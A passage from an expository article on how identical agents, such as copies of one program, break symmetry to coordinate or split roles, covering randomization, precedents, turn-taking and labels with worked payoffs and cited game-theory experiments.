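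They also measured the damage in the fragile cases by altering the payoffs very slightly in the worst possible way and letting all players switch at once to whatever was then best for each. The original payoff fell by between 56% and 90% on average. Arbitrary payoffs don't represent any particular kind of task, so these percentages aren't estimates for deployed systems, but they suggest that the taxi game isn't a rare exception.

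### When copies shouldn't try to split

Tossing coins makes sense for the taxis because a failed split leaves them no worse off. They still serve one group, as they would have without the coins. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a failed split leaves the agents much worse off. Ten robots each choose action a, b or c. If all choose a, the reward is 1. If exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, the reward is slightly higher, at 1 + ε. Any other combination earns 0.

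If the robots aim for the larger reward, they do best by each choosing b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise. By the volunteer formula, they succeed with probability 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so they earn about 0.39 × (1 + ε) on average. Always choosing a earns 1, so trying for the split is worthwhile only if its reward is more than about 2.6 times the safe one. Mixing a with the other two actions is worse still, because the robots also earn 0 whenever some choose a and others don't.

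Having all ten robots choose a is also a stable solution. Because it is deterministic, no small change improves on it, even an asymmetric one. If one robot chooses differently, the reward drops to zero, and all ten would have to change at once to reach the better outcome.

Between these extremes, it can be best to try only occasionally. Emmons and colleagues imagine two robots on one team that arrive at a resource only one of them can use. Each can be cautious or aggressive. If both are cautious, one of them gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, that robot gets it. If both are aggressive, they destroy it. The resource is worth 6 to a robot with high need and 4 to a robot with low need. The two levels are equally likely, and each robot knows only its own need.

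If both robots are always cautious, the team gets 5 on average. The best shared plan is for a robot to be cautious when its need is low and aggressive with probability 1/6 when its need is high. Aggression by a high-need robot gains only 1 on average when the other has low need and is cautious, but a clash between two aggressive robots loses 6. With these payoffs, the plan is worth about 5.04. Emmons and colleagues report 4.28 because they value every random allocation at 4, even when a high-need robot might win. If the robots could agree that only one of them would be aggressive, and only when its need was high, the team would get 5.25.

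### When both want the same role

A conflict of interest makes a split less likely. Bhaskar analyses a general version of the boxing and ballet game, in which a successful split pays x for insisting and 1 for giving way, and a failed one still pays nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium each player insists with some probability p that leaves the other indifferent. Insisting pays x when the other gives way, so it is worth (1 − p)x on average. Giving way pays 1 when the other insists, so it is worth p. The two are equal when p = x/(1 + x), and the players then take different roles with probability

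2p(1 − p) = 2x/(1 + x)².

When x is 1, neither role is better and the probability is 1/2, as for the taxis. As x rises, both players insist and collide more often.

| x | Chance of a split in equilibrium | Each player's average payoff in equilibrium | Each player's average payoff with fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 48% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 38% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.91 | 2.75 |
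| 100 | 2% | 0.99 | 25.25 |

The boxing and ballet example has payoffs of 3 and 2, the same ratio as x = 1.5. A conflict this mild does little harm, but a large one is very damaging. In equilibrium, a player's average payoff is x/(1 + x), which stays below 1 however large the prize for insisting becomes. Both players therefore do worse on average than if they had accepted the lesser role in a successful split.

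The copies would do better with fair coins whenever x isn't 1, as the last column shows. But fair coins aren't an equilibrium, because against a fair coin insisting is worth x/2 and giving way only 1/2. Whether copies can use them anyway depends on how each one treats the other's choice. If each takes the other's coin as given, both will insist and get nothing. A copy that expects the other to follow the same rule it does will compare rules that both would follow and find that the fair coin is best, which is Hofstadter's reasoning about the die. A programmer who writes the rule for both copies, and can keep them from changing it, doesn't need to settle which view is right.

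### Why the coins must be independent

All these probabilities assume that the agents draw independently. Two taxis that share a random seed get a total of 1 every time, as they would without coins. Patil and colleagues include this in their definition of homogeneous players, who produce the same output whenever they receive the same input and the same random bits.

With independent draws, copies that can exchange messages do much better than copies that can't. Each can draw a number between one and a million rather than a task, announce it, and then follow a shared rule, such as "the higher number takes the first task". By the formula for N agents and K targets, the chance that two copies draw the same number is one in a million. For ten copies, the chance that any two numbers match is about 45 in a million.

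Real machines don't always draw as independently as this assumes. Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker (2021), in *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing*, cite a finding that more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same random keys for SSH, a system for secure remote login. They also cite a survey of certificates for RSA, another kind of encryption, in which one key in 172 shared a factor with another certificate's key. Independent draws from such a large range should almost never coincide. But computers usually get their random numbers from deterministic generators, and the generators on different machines can start from the same state.

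Fraigniaud and colleagues worked out how much independence a group of otherwise identical machines needs to elect a leader. Each machine gets its random bits from one source, but several machines may share a source. When the machines communicate by posting anonymous messages that all can read, those with the same source always remain in the same state, so none of them can become the only leader. Such a group can elect a leader if and only if at least one machine has a source to itself. Ten machines that share five sources in pairs cannot elect a leader, however many random bits they draw. If nine share a source and the tenth has its own, the tenth machine's bits eventually differ from the others', and all the machines can then recognize it as the leader.

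Private channels between the machines help because machines from different groups can pair off. Suppose three machines use one source and two use another. Each of the two pairs off with one of the three, and the machine left without a partner becomes the leader. With groups of four and two, two machines are left over, and they may be in exactly the same state. In general, if the group sizes have no common divisor greater than 1, the machines can elect a leader however their channels are arranged. Otherwise, some arrangement of the channels makes an election impossible.

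## Trying again until the choices differ

Two taxis that each toss a coin choose the same group half the time. If they toss again every morning, the chance that they choose the same group ten days running is about one in a thousand. Once they choose different groups, they can stop tossing. Suppose Auto went to the home group on Tuesday and Mobile went to the work group. Both know this, so each can return to its own group every day after that.

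Haller and Crawford studied how players can best use such precedents, meaning past outcomes that guide the next choice. In their repeated games, the players have identical preferences but can't agree on a plan beforehand. According to Goyal and Janssen's *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (1996), the players also see and remember every action and payoff, communicate only through their actions, and value a payoff less the later it comes.

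A precedent can distinguish players, actions, or both. On Wednesday, "the taxi that went home yesterday" identifies Auto as well as a name would. If the taxis needed to meet but had no shared names for the groups, "the place where we met yesterday" would identify one.

### Attainable strategies

Before there is any precedent, the players can use only what Haller and Crawford call attainable strategies. As Goyal and Janssen report the definition, players must follow identical strategies as long as nothing distinguishes their positions, and each player's strategy must treat actions symmetrically as long as nothing distinguishes those actions. An attainable strategy combination is optimal if it gives the players the highest payoff over the whole repeated game. If the players' positions and actions all had commonly known names from the start, every combination would be attainable and the best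 ones would succeed in the first round.

Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, define this restriction exactly for games in which every combination of actions either wins or loses. A renaming may swap the players and exchange the names of their actions, but it must preserve which combinations win and what happened in each past round. If some renaming turns player i's action a into player j's action b, then i must choose a with the same probability as j chooses b. Each round adds to the history, so fewer renamings may remain possible, and the players may then have more freedom to choose differently.

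The two people in separate rooms each have a pair of unmarked buttons. At the start a renaming can turn any button into any other, so each person has to press each button with probability 1/2. If they win, each can tell the button they pressed from the one they didn't, so they can both press the same button again and be sure to win. If they lose, they can also tell their buttons apart, but this doesn't help, because they lose again whether both repeat their choice or both change it. They would win if only one of them changed, but they have no way to decide which one, so they have to toss coins again.

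After a day when both taxis went home, they are in the same position. They share names for the groups, so only the part of the definition about players restricts them.

### The value of a second chance

With two actions, the best attainable plan is to choose evenly at random until the first success and then keep what worked. The players could also alternate between the two successful outcomes, but then they would have to agree on which rule to follow. Each random attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so the first success comes in the second round on average. Bhaskar calculates that even if the game is repeated only once, players who follow this plan succeed in the second round with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 if they ignore the first result and choose at random again.

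The value of the whole plan depends on the players' patience. Let d be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, so that a payoff in the next round is worth d times the same payoff now. It can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. Let V be the value of the plan as a share of what the players would get if they succeeded in every round. With probability 1/2 they succeed at once and get the full value, 1. Otherwise they get nothing this round and are back where they started in the next one, which is worth dV. So

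V = 1/2 + dV/2, which gives V = 1/(2 − d).

At d = 0.9 this is 0.91. Players who tossed coins every round and ignored precedents would get only 0.5, however patient they were. For the taxis, V is the share they get of the extra payoff from splitting up, since they earn 1 every day even if they fail to split up.

### How a third action can help

Now suppose the two people have three unmarked buttons each, and each button in one room wins with exactly one in the other. Their chance of winning in the first round falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But if they lose, they are certain to win in the second round.

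The three winning pairs can be called red, blue and green. If the first person presses red and the second presses blue, they lose. They lose again if both repeat their choices or if each switches to the other's colour. That leaves green, the one colour neither has tried, and both can work this out without knowing who is "first" and who is "second". Goyal and Janssen find that the only optimal plan is to choose each colour with equal probability in the first round, repeat a success, and after a failure switch to the colour that the first round hasn't ruled out.

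The players get the full value with probability 1/3 and otherwise get it one round late, so the plan is worth 1/3 + 2d/3. At d = 0.9 this is 0.93, slightly more than with two actions. The third action helps whenever d is above one half. Less patient players prefer two actions because they care more about the first round.

This advantage doesn't carry over to games where the players must choose differently. Two agents who both picked the red task can now tell red from the other tasks, but nothing distinguishes one agent from the other. They have to randomize again, though with three tasks they choose different ones with probability 2/3 each time. The value is V = 2/3 + dV/3, or 2/(3 − d).

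| Discount factor | Two actions, matching or splitting | Three actions, matching without shared names | Three actions, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| 0.9 | 90.9% | 93.3% | 95.2% |
| 0.99 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

Very patient players lose little in any of these games, because they spend nearly all their time after the first success.

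### Fastest on average and fastest for certain

Kuusisto and Rönnholm worked out the fastest ways for two players to match their choices when each has m options and they share no names for the options. Play stops at the first match. They measure speed by the average number of rounds needed to match and by the number of rounds within which a match is certain.

The players can be guaranteed to choose the same option eventually only if the number of options, m, is odd. They then use a rule called loop avoidance, which here means choosing only options that neither has tried. Each failure uses up two options, so if they keep failing, one is eventually left and both choose it. This takes at most (m + 1)/2 rounds, and no other rule can guarantee success as quickly. If m is even, the players may use up all the options in pairs. With four options, for example, one player may try a and then c while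 the other tries b and then d. No untried option is left, and the history looks the same from both sides, so no rule can guarantee success by any deadline.

A different rule, wait-or-move, is often faster on average. After a failed first round, each player tosses a coin between repeating their own first choice and moving to the option that matches the other player's first choice. They keep tossing until exactly one of them moves away from their first choice, which brings them together. Kuusisto and Rönnholm compare this to two people trying to pass on a pavement. The first round succeeds with probability 1/m, and after a failure the players need two more rounds on average, so the average is

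1/m × 1 + (1 − 1/m) × 3 = 3 − 2/m.

The average number of rounds stays below three even with thousands of options, because after the first round the players need to consider only two of them.

| Options | Matching without shared names, best average | Matching without shared names, certain within | Splitting, best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 rounds | never certain | 2 rounds |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2 rounds | 1.50 |
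| 4 | 2.50 | never certain | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 3 rounds | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2.67 | never certain | 1.20 |
| 7 | 2.71 | 4 rounds | 1.17 |
| 100 | 2.98 | never certain | 1.01 |

The last column follows from the probability, 1 − 1/m, that two agents differ when each chooses uniformly at random among m options. They need m/(m − 1) rounds on average. As with electing a leader, no fixed number of rounds guarantees that their choices will differ, whether m is odd or even.

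In the matching games, loop avoidance is the fastest rule on average with three or five options. From six options up, wait-or-move is the fastest, because it gives an even chance of success and trying new options gives a smaller one. With seven options, loop avoidance guarantees success within four rounds but takes 3 on average, while wait-or-move takes 2.71 on average but could go on forever. With four options, infinitely many rules are equally good, because after a failed first round the players need two more rounds on average whether they stick to the two options they have used, try the two new ones, or mix between them in any proportion.

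Failures to match can also make the players distinguishable. In an example from Kuusisto and Rönnholm with five options, one player first chooses a and the other chooses b. The player who chose a then moves to b, while the other moves to c. Their histories now differ because one moved to an option already in use and the other to a new one. The options a, b and c also each have a different place in those histories, so if the players have a rule for which of the three to use, they are sure to match in the third round.

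Wait-or-move works not just in matching games but in every two-player game where each combination of choices either wins or loses. If random choices in the first round win with probability p, the players need at most 3 − 2p rounds on average. Matching without shared names is the slowest game of its size, except at size three, where the slowest game takes about 1.93 rounds and matching takes 1.67.

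### Giving something up for a precedent

Haller and Crawford also analyse games in which players sometimes start with a dominated action, hoping to set a useful precedent. A dominated action is worse in that round than some alternative, whatever the other player does.

The taxi game shows how this can help. Suppose there is a short road and a long road to each group, and each taxi sees which road the other took. The long road delays the passengers and lowers the team's payoff by a small amount c each time a taxi uses it, so in a single round no taxi should take it. But when the game repeats, suppose each taxi tosses one coin to choose the group and another to choose the road. If both go home by different roads, they have failed to split up, but they can now use the difference in roads to split up the next day, with a rule such as "whoever took the long road goes to work tomorrow".

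The second coin raises the chance that the taxis can be told apart after a given day from 1/2 to 3/4, and lowers the average number of days on which a group misses its ride from 1 to 2/3. But the taxis together make an average of 4/3 trips by the long road before they can be told apart. If later days count as much as the first, the second coin is worthwhile whenever c is less than a quarter of the value of serving a group. Impatient taxis would accept only a smaller cost, because the cost comes before the benefit.

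The long road is useful only because it gives the taxis one more way to differ. A signal that both could see, such as a randomly chosen roof light, would do the same without either taxi having to take the long road.

### Why the best attainable plan is an equilibrium

An optimal attainable plan is the best that players can do under the restriction that they treat alike everything they cannot yet tell apart. Haller and Crawford show that optimal play is consistent with subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, whatever has happened so far. This includes changing to a strategy that ignores the restriction.

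This holds for the taxis because neither can gain by changing its own strategy while the other is tossing a fair coin, or by switching once they have made different choices.

The general reason is similar to the one Emmons and colleagues give for games with a common payoff. If one player could gain by changing strategy alone, all the interchangeable players could gain by making the same change with a small probability. Here the change may also depend on an action's name, which the players don't share. The player can then pick at random among all the actions the name might refer to, since they are all worth the same against an attainable strategy.

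This means that copies following the best attainable plan don't need anyone to hold them to it.

### When agents can't see what the others did

So far the players have seen each other's choices, but in larger organizations people may only learn that something went wrong. *Learning from Failure* (Blume and Franco, 2002) models a group in which some combinations of actions succeed and the rest fail. Nobody knows which combinations succeed, and the members observe one another's actions imperfectly. They play until they succeed or run out of time. Blume and Franco limit the members to attainable strategies and prove that optimal attainable strategies exist and are Nash equilibria.

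Where they can solve for the best strategies, they also find that members should respond more slowly to failure if the future matters more, the organization is larger or success is less likely. A small version of the game, from *Organizational Learning* (Franco, Blume and Duffy, 2004), shows why the future has this effect. Two players have two actions each, only one of the four combinations succeeds, and neither player sees what the other does. Suppose every combination is equally likely to be the right one, and the players have chosen at random and failed.

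If they have one more attempt, both should switch. That takes them to a new combination for certain, and it is the right one with probability 1/3. If they have two more attempts, each player has three sensible plans:

- switch now and stay with the new action
- switch now and then switch back
- wait now and switch next time

Two players who follow the same plan test only one new combination in the two attempts, while players who follow different plans test two. So they again do best by differing, and each should choose among the three plans with equal probability. Each then switches after the first failure with probability 2/3. Their chance of success in the two attempts is 5/9, compared with 1/2 if both always switched after the first failure. If they could agree on who follows which plan, it would be 2/3.

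*Decentralized learning from failure* (Blume and Mitchell Franco, 2007) examines the same kind of problem without a time limit. However long the agents have been failing, the best plan has them keep randomizing occasionally, because stopping for good could leave the group stuck on a failing combination. But the probabilities they use have no fixed minimum, so some of their random changes become very unlikely.

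*Decentralized Organizational Learning* used a laboratory experiment to test how people cope with partners who are learning at the same time. The results supported the theory's predictions about how behaviour changes with conditions such as firm size and the discount factor.

### Whether people find the best plan

The best plan for three unmarked buttons requires both players to notice that one option is left. *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge* (Blume and Gneezy, 2010) tested whether people notice such things, using a disk with five equal sectors, two black and three white. Two players each picked a sector and earned money if they picked the same one. The experimenters turned the disk at random for each player and could flip it over, so players couldn't use a rule like "the top sector" or "the black sector further clockwise".

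One white sector is still unique because it is the only one equally far from both black sectors. It lies between them if they are apart and opposite them if they are side by side. The same pattern would arise on a plain disk after a failed first round, when two players had picked different sectors and marked them.

| Both players choose at random among | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| all five sectors | 20% |
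| the three white sectors | 33% |
| the two black sectors | 50% |
| the unique white sector alone | 100% |

Players who don't notice the unique sector do best by choosing a black sector. A player who does notice it has to guess whether their partner has too. If every partner chooses either the unique sector or a random black one, the unique sector is the better choice only if more than a third of them choose it.

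To separate these two difficulties, Blume and Gneezy had people play against themselves as well as against a partner. People playing against themselves made two choices that needed to match, so they didn't have to guess what anyone else had noticed. The comparison used five sessions with 30 different people in each and covered both arrangements of the black sectors.

Some people failed to match even themselves, so the reasoning was too hard for them. Others played differently against a partner than against themselves, which suggests they had found the unique sector but doubted their partner had. Copies of one program should have less reason for this doubt. A copy that finds the sector can expect the other to find it too, as long as turning the disk doesn't affect their reasoning.

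Blume and Gneezy then gave some players a choice between the disk game and an alternative that paid at least as much on average as matching on black, but less than a sure match. Choosing the disk game made sense for a player who had found the unique sector and hoped the partner would realize this. Some players used the choice as a signal. People whose partners had chosen the disk game picked the unique sector more often than people in the ordinary game.

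An earlier experiment on repeated play, *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games*, found that people learned optimally when the task was easy and they had little information. Irrelevant information and more complex tasks hindered this learning. Even when there was only one best strategy, people didn't always use it.

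## Agreeing on what happens after the tie is broken

Once the taxis have split up, they stay apart if both repeat their last choice or both swap groups every day. If one repeats and the other swaps, they end up at the same group.

Haller and Crawford mention both ways of building on a first success and treat them as equally good. Goyal and Janssen object that this leaves the players with another coordination problem, because they now have to choose the same rule without talking. Two players of good will can each look for a plan that is best for both and do their part of it, but if several plans are equally good, they may choose different ones.

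The difficulty disappears when there is only one best plan, as with three unmarked buttons. After a success, each player can identify the button that worked but can't tell the other two apart, so repeating is the only sure way to succeed again. With two buttons, the players would also succeed if they both switched, so there are two best plans.

Even after a longer run of successes, a player can't be sure which rule the other is following. If the taxis have kept their groups for ten days, they may be following "always repeat" or "repeat for ten days, then swap". Goyal and Janssen adapt an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. One player calls the two options TOP and BOTTOM. The other calls them TOTTOM and BOP, words that, in the first player's terms, exchange meanings on a certain date. If the players first succeed just before that date and then both stick to "the same" option, they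 fail, and each may accuse the other of switching. Nobody speaks like this, but the example shows that "do the same again" works only if the players agree on what counts as the same.

Goyal and Janssen also consider players who start with beliefs about each other's whole strategy and update them as they play, as in a model by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Suppose one player always chooses R. If the other player initially gave "always R" even a small probability, they become almost certain of it after enough rounds. Otherwise, they may keep expecting a switch in every round, and the two never coordinate. So this kind of learning works only if the starting beliefs give the right rule some probability. Goyal and Janssen conclude that people must share some conventions before they can develop others.

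### What it costs to follow different rules

Bhaskar makes the same objection with a payoff table. Two players play twice, and each success is worth 1. They toss fair coins in the first round and toss again if they fail. If they succeed, they can either keep their roles or swap them in the second round. Bhaskar calls keeping them the bourgeois convention, because it turns a lucky first result into a lasting right, and calls swapping them the egalitarian convention.

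The players succeed in the first round with probability 1/2. If they follow the same rule, a first success guarantees a second one, so their average total is

1/2 + (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1.25.

If they follow different rules, a first success guarantees a failure in the second round, and the average total is

1/2 + (1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 0.75.

| | Second player repeats | Second player swaps |
|---|---|---|
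| First player repeats | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| First player swaps | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Bhaskar's 1997 draft has 1.5 where this table has 1.25, but 1.5 doesn't fit the draft's own probability of 3/4 for a success in the second round.

Choosing between the two rules is a matching game. If nothing distinguishes the two rules, each player has to pick one at random, and their average total is 1. They would get the same average by ignoring the first round and tossing coins twice, so the precedent no longer helps them, because a player who decides at random whether to repeat or swap is tossing another fair coin.

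### Why copies can agree on a rule

Choosing a rule is a matching problem, so copies can solve it by choosing deterministically before the first coin toss. This is an inference from the definitions of copies and matching games. Goyal and Janssen write about separate rational players, not copies, as does Bhaskar.

The copies should choose the rule before they split up, or in a way that doesn't depend on who went where. After the split, their inputs differ because Auto remembers going home and Mobile remembers going to work, so a program that makes a fresh decision at that point could send both to the home group. They also mustn't choose the rule by independent coin tosses, which would bring their average back down to 1.

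None of this helps if different people programmed the two taxis. One programmer may have thought it obvious to repeat a success, and the other may have thought it fairer to swap, so neither taxi can work out the other's rule by examining its own. They need either a shared custom or a difference in payoffs that favours one rule.

### How a conflict of interest can help

Bhaskar's main result is that even a slight conflict of interest creates such a difference. In the general version of the boxing and ballet game, when one player insists and the other gives way, the first gets x and the second gets 1. Suppose x is greater than 1 and the couple will meet twice. If they keep their roles after a first success, the player who insisted gets 2x in total and the other gets 2. If they swap, both get x + 1. Players who expect to keep their roles have more reason to insist at the start, so they collide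 more often.

When x = 3 and both rounds count equally, the equilibrium payoff in a single round is 0.75, so each player expects 0.75 from the second round if the first one fails. Let p be the probability that the other player insists. If the players keep their roles after a success, insisting is worth 6(1 − p) + 0.75p and giving way is worth 2p + 0.75(1 − p), so the two choices are equally good when p is about 0.81. If the players swap roles after a success, the choices are equally good when p is 1/2.

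| After a first success, the players | Chance that each insists in round one | Chance of a split in round one | Each player's average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignore it | 75% | 38% | 1.50 |
| keep their roles | 81% | 31% | 1.76 |
| swap roles | 50% | 50% | 2.38 |

With x = 1.5, swapping is better than keeping by only 0.07, and with x = 1 the two are equally good. But any difference is enough for Bhaskar's argument, which assumes that rational players will choose the best symmetric equilibrium if it is unique.

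The result also holds for two rounds of chicken. In some versions of that game, the prospect of taking turns makes the drivers less likely to choose differently. They still do better on average, because in equilibrium they go straight more often than is good for the pair. Bhaskar sees a similar problem in pollution permits that governments hand out according to past emissions. If firms expect this, they have a reason to pollute more beforehand.

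Players who care enough about future rounds can face their original coordination problem again. If the game goes on forever and the discount factor is at most one half, the single best rule is that whoever got the better role first gives it up for good. At exactly one half, this rule makes the players' totals equal, because the first round is worth as much as all the later rounds together. Above one half, infinitely many schedules make the totals equal, and the players again have to guess which one to follow.

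### Why unequal rewards lead to delay

*Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, 2012) extends the analysis to any number of players. In its allocation game, n players each claim one of n roles with different payoffs. If they all claim different roles, each gets their role's payoff; otherwise, everyone gets nothing.

Players who follow the same strategy can still end up with different payoffs. For example, they could toss fair coins until they get different results and then keep their roles forever. Kuzmics and colleagues show that, if the players are patient enough, symmetric strategies can produce almost any division of payoffs that asymmetric ones can. But most very unequal divisions aren't equilibria, because a player who expects the winner to do much better than the loser won't toss a fair coin.

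Suppose there are two roles, worth 1 and 0, and two extremely patient players who use the same probabilities in every round until they take different roles. From then on, the winner gets a share s of the total and the loser gets 1 − s. If s is above one half, both players insist almost every time, so a player who gives way almost certainly becomes the loser at once and gets 1 − s. In equilibrium, insisting must be worth the same as giving way, so before the tie is broken each player expects only 1 − s.

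| Winner's share after the split | Loser's share | What each expects before the split | Total lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | none |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | half |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | all |

More patience doesn't reduce this loss, because players who mind delay less also hold out longer. Kuzmics and colleagues prove that in every allocation game, no equilibrium can be both unequal and close to efficient if players keep the same probabilities until they split. In the game with payoffs of 1 and 0, they also let the probabilities change from round to round. Even then, as players become very patient, neither role can be worth more than three quarters of the total when the game begins.

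These limits arise because each player is tempted to insist, so they don't apply to the taxis, which share one payoff, or to copies whose programmer makes them toss fair coins.

### Fair ways to take turns

Simple alternation slightly favours whoever gets the better role first. Call that player A and the other B. In the order ABAB..., each of A's turns in the better role comes one round before B's, so if the players discount later rounds, A's lead grows with every pair of turns. Swapping the second pair, to give ABBA, cancels most of that lead. Adding a copy of those four turns with A and B swapped gives ABBABAAB, and repeatedly extending the order in this way produces the Thue–Morse sequence.

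The table shows A's lead after eight rounds with d = 0.9. The unit is the difference between the two roles' payoffs in a single round.

| Who gets the better role | A's lead |
|---|---|
| AAAAAAAA | 5.70 |
| ABABABAB | 0.30 |
| ABBAABBA | 0.03 |
| ABBABAAB | 0.007 |

Kuzmics and colleagues show that if very patient players always give the better role to whoever is behind, they end up following the Thue–Morse sequence. For any fixed length, this sequence leaves sufficiently patient players with a smaller gap between them than any repeating pattern of that length.

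Always favouring the player who is behind does not always give the most equal outcome in a finite game. With five rounds left and d = 11/12, this rule gives the order ABBAB and leaves a gap of 0.69, while the order AABBB leaves a gap of only 0.40. Kuzmics and Rogers (2012), in *A comment on "Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games"*, corrected the claim in Bhaskar's published article that the rule was always the most equal.

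The Thue–Morse sequence is also harder to follow than alternation. No machine with a fixed number of internal states can produce it, because the machine would have to keep counting rounds. Alternation between two players needs only three states, one for choosing at random and one for each role. With n players, any plan that becomes fully efficient as the players become more patient needs at least n + 1 states, and a rotation in which everyone moves to the next role each round needs no more than that.

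Rotation is the simplest plan of this kind for most payoffs, but with three or more roles the players still have to agree on an order. Kuzmics and colleagues suggest that the natural choice is to move from lower to higher payoffs.

### How people take turns

Kuzmics and colleagues ran 13 laboratory sessions at Caltech in 2010 to find out which rule people use. Five sessions had students play in pairs, and eight had them play in groups of three. Each student played ten matches, with new anonymous partners every time. Some matches lasted 20 rounds, and others had a 1 in 12 chance of ending after each round.

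In the pairs, the better role paid 30 points and the other paid 10 or 1. Once the two players had taken different roles, they succeeded in 93% of the remaining rounds. Of the pairs with any rounds left, 81% alternated roles from then on without a mistake. In one session, the screen showed how far each player was ahead or behind, which the experimenters thought might encourage the Thue–Morse order, but 74% of pairs still alternated perfectly.

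The students' choices before the first success also suggest that they expected to take turns. In the two sessions where pairs played matches of random length, students claimed the better role 55% of the time with payoffs of 30 and 10, and 49% with payoffs of 30 and 1. The equilibrium predictions are 57% and 63% for players who expect to alternate, but at least 96% for players who expect to keep their roles. However, statistical tests rejected the precise predictions in all but one session.

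Groups of three had more trouble, and the information they received made a large difference. All groups saw only their own payoffs until their first success. After that, some also saw what everyone had chosen.

| | Pairs | Threes, own payoffs only | Threes, choices shown after first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds after the first success | 93% | 34% | 68% |
| Groups that took turns perfectly from then on | 81% | 3% | 30% |
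| Groups taking turns at the end | 89% | 5% | 52% |

When the roles paid 30, 20 and 10, one player in each group that coordinated well kept the middle role, which already paid the average, while the others alternated between the high- and low-paying roles. With other payoffs, the players in every group that rotated moved from lower to higher payoffs. The buttons on the screen were in the same order, so the students may have been following a left-to-right rule.

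These results weaken the objection as a prediction about people, since most pairs of strangers did settle on the same rule. But one role always paid more in these games, which is the case where Bhaskar's argument supports taking turns. The students may also have arrived with a custom of taking turns, which Goyal and Janssen would count as an existing convention. The experiment doesn't show what strangers do when both roles are equally good.

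Lau and Mui had already analyzed turn taking in the repeated battle of the sexes in 2008, and Kuzmics and colleagues describe Lau and Mui's equilibrium as a special case of rotation. In a later experiment by Cason, Lau and Mui, people who had learned to take turns could teach it to new partners. Teaching is therefore another way for strangers to come to share a rule, though it takes time and a partner willing to learn.

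### Many agents and several resources

Arranging a rotation is harder with many agents, especially if they don't know how many others there are. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) proposes a method that doesn't require arranging one. Identical wireless devices have data to send over a few channels, and if two use the same channel at once, both transmissions fail. All the devices can observe a signal unrelated to the channels, such as a common clock or the decimal part of a share price.

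Each device keeps a table that lists a channel for each value of the signal, initially chosen at random. When a value comes up, the device transmits on the channel listed for it. The device keeps the entry if the transmission succeeds and deletes it with a fixed probability if the transmission collides with another. A device with no entry for the current value listens to a random channel and, if that channel is free, claims it for that value.

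The devices follow the bourgeois convention separately for each signal value. They don't need to agree on an order for taking turns, because each value has its own lottery and a device that loses one may win another. Eventually every channel has exactly one user for each value. With a single channel and a single value, the average time to reach this state grows with the logarithm of the number of devices.

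More signal values make the result fairer. Cigler and Faltings measure fairness with the Jain index, which is 1 when every device gets the same number of turns and close to 0 when one of many devices gets them all. For N devices, C channels and K signal values, the index is

CK / (CK + N − C).

With 64 devices and 32 channels, the fairness index is 0.5 with one signal value and 0.95 with 20. With one channel, the devices need about 1,200 values to reach 0.95. In simulations, the outcome was fairer when devices that already had many turns were more willing to give way after a collision. Cigler and Faltings report that another team used the method in a real wireless network, with the transmitted data as the signal. The method carried two to three times as much traffic as methods in which devices keep choosing at random.

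This works for devices that cooperate, but a selfish device could transmit all the time until the others gave up. In *Symmetric Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation* (2014), Cigler and Faltings look for rules that selfish agents would also follow. They define the price of anonymity as the best total payoff agents could get with assigned roles, divided by the total they get when they must start out alike.

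For the bourgeois convention with few resources, this price is infinite. Suppose two agents want one resource, using it alone gives a payoff of 1 per round, a collision gives each agent −1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Whoever first gets the resource keeps it forever, which is worth 10. Giving way is worth 0, so if the other agent tries with probability p, trying and giving way are equally good when 10(1 − p) = p. Each agent therefore tries with probability 10/11, and the losses from collisions cancel the gains from getting the resource on average.

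The 2012 conference version of the paper, *Symmetric Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation*, describes an alternative called the market convention. Agents pay for each successful use, and the price is high enough that each wants the resource for only one value of the signal. With one resource and as many signal values as agents, everyone eventually gets a turn, so losing an early round matters less, the agents collide less often, and the price of anonymity becomes finite. But each additional use must be worth less to an agent than the one before, and someone may have to set the price of use. Cigler and Faltings suggest a central authority that adjusts it according to how quickly the agents are settling into their turns.

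## Labels, positions and outside signals

The taxis could skip the coin tosses if somebody painted a 1 on one roof and a 2 on the other. With the rule "taxi 1 takes the home group and taxi 2 takes the work group", they would split up on the first morning. They would still be running the same program, but on different inputs.

Labels can give identical agents different roles only if the labels differ. A priority written into the software, such as "this car goes first", is the same in every copy. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) make this objection to methods that assign roles in advance in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*. They also cite news reports of self-driving cars from one company that blocked each other at narrow intersections and in parking lots.

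The taxis also have to know their labels. If Auto can read the number on its roof but Mobile can't and tosses a coin instead, they split up only half the time. Some rules require each taxi to know the other's number as well. If the taxis have the serial numbers 4071 and 5563, the rule "the lower number takes the home group" works only if each knows both numbers. The rule "odd numbers take the home group" requires a taxi to know only its own number, but it sends both of these taxis to the home group.

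And the taxis have to follow the same rule about which label gets which role.

### Two robots and two charging bays

In an example from Qi and colleagues, two robots start in the middle of a room with one charging bay on the left and one on the right. Each bay can charge one robot at a time, and the robots choose at the same moment. Numbering the robots 1 and 2 tells them apart, but they also need a shared rule for matching numbers to bays, because "robot 1 goes left" and "robot 1 goes right" work equally well.

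| | Robot 2 follows "1 left, 2 right" | Robot 2 follows "1 right, 2 left" |
|---|---|---|
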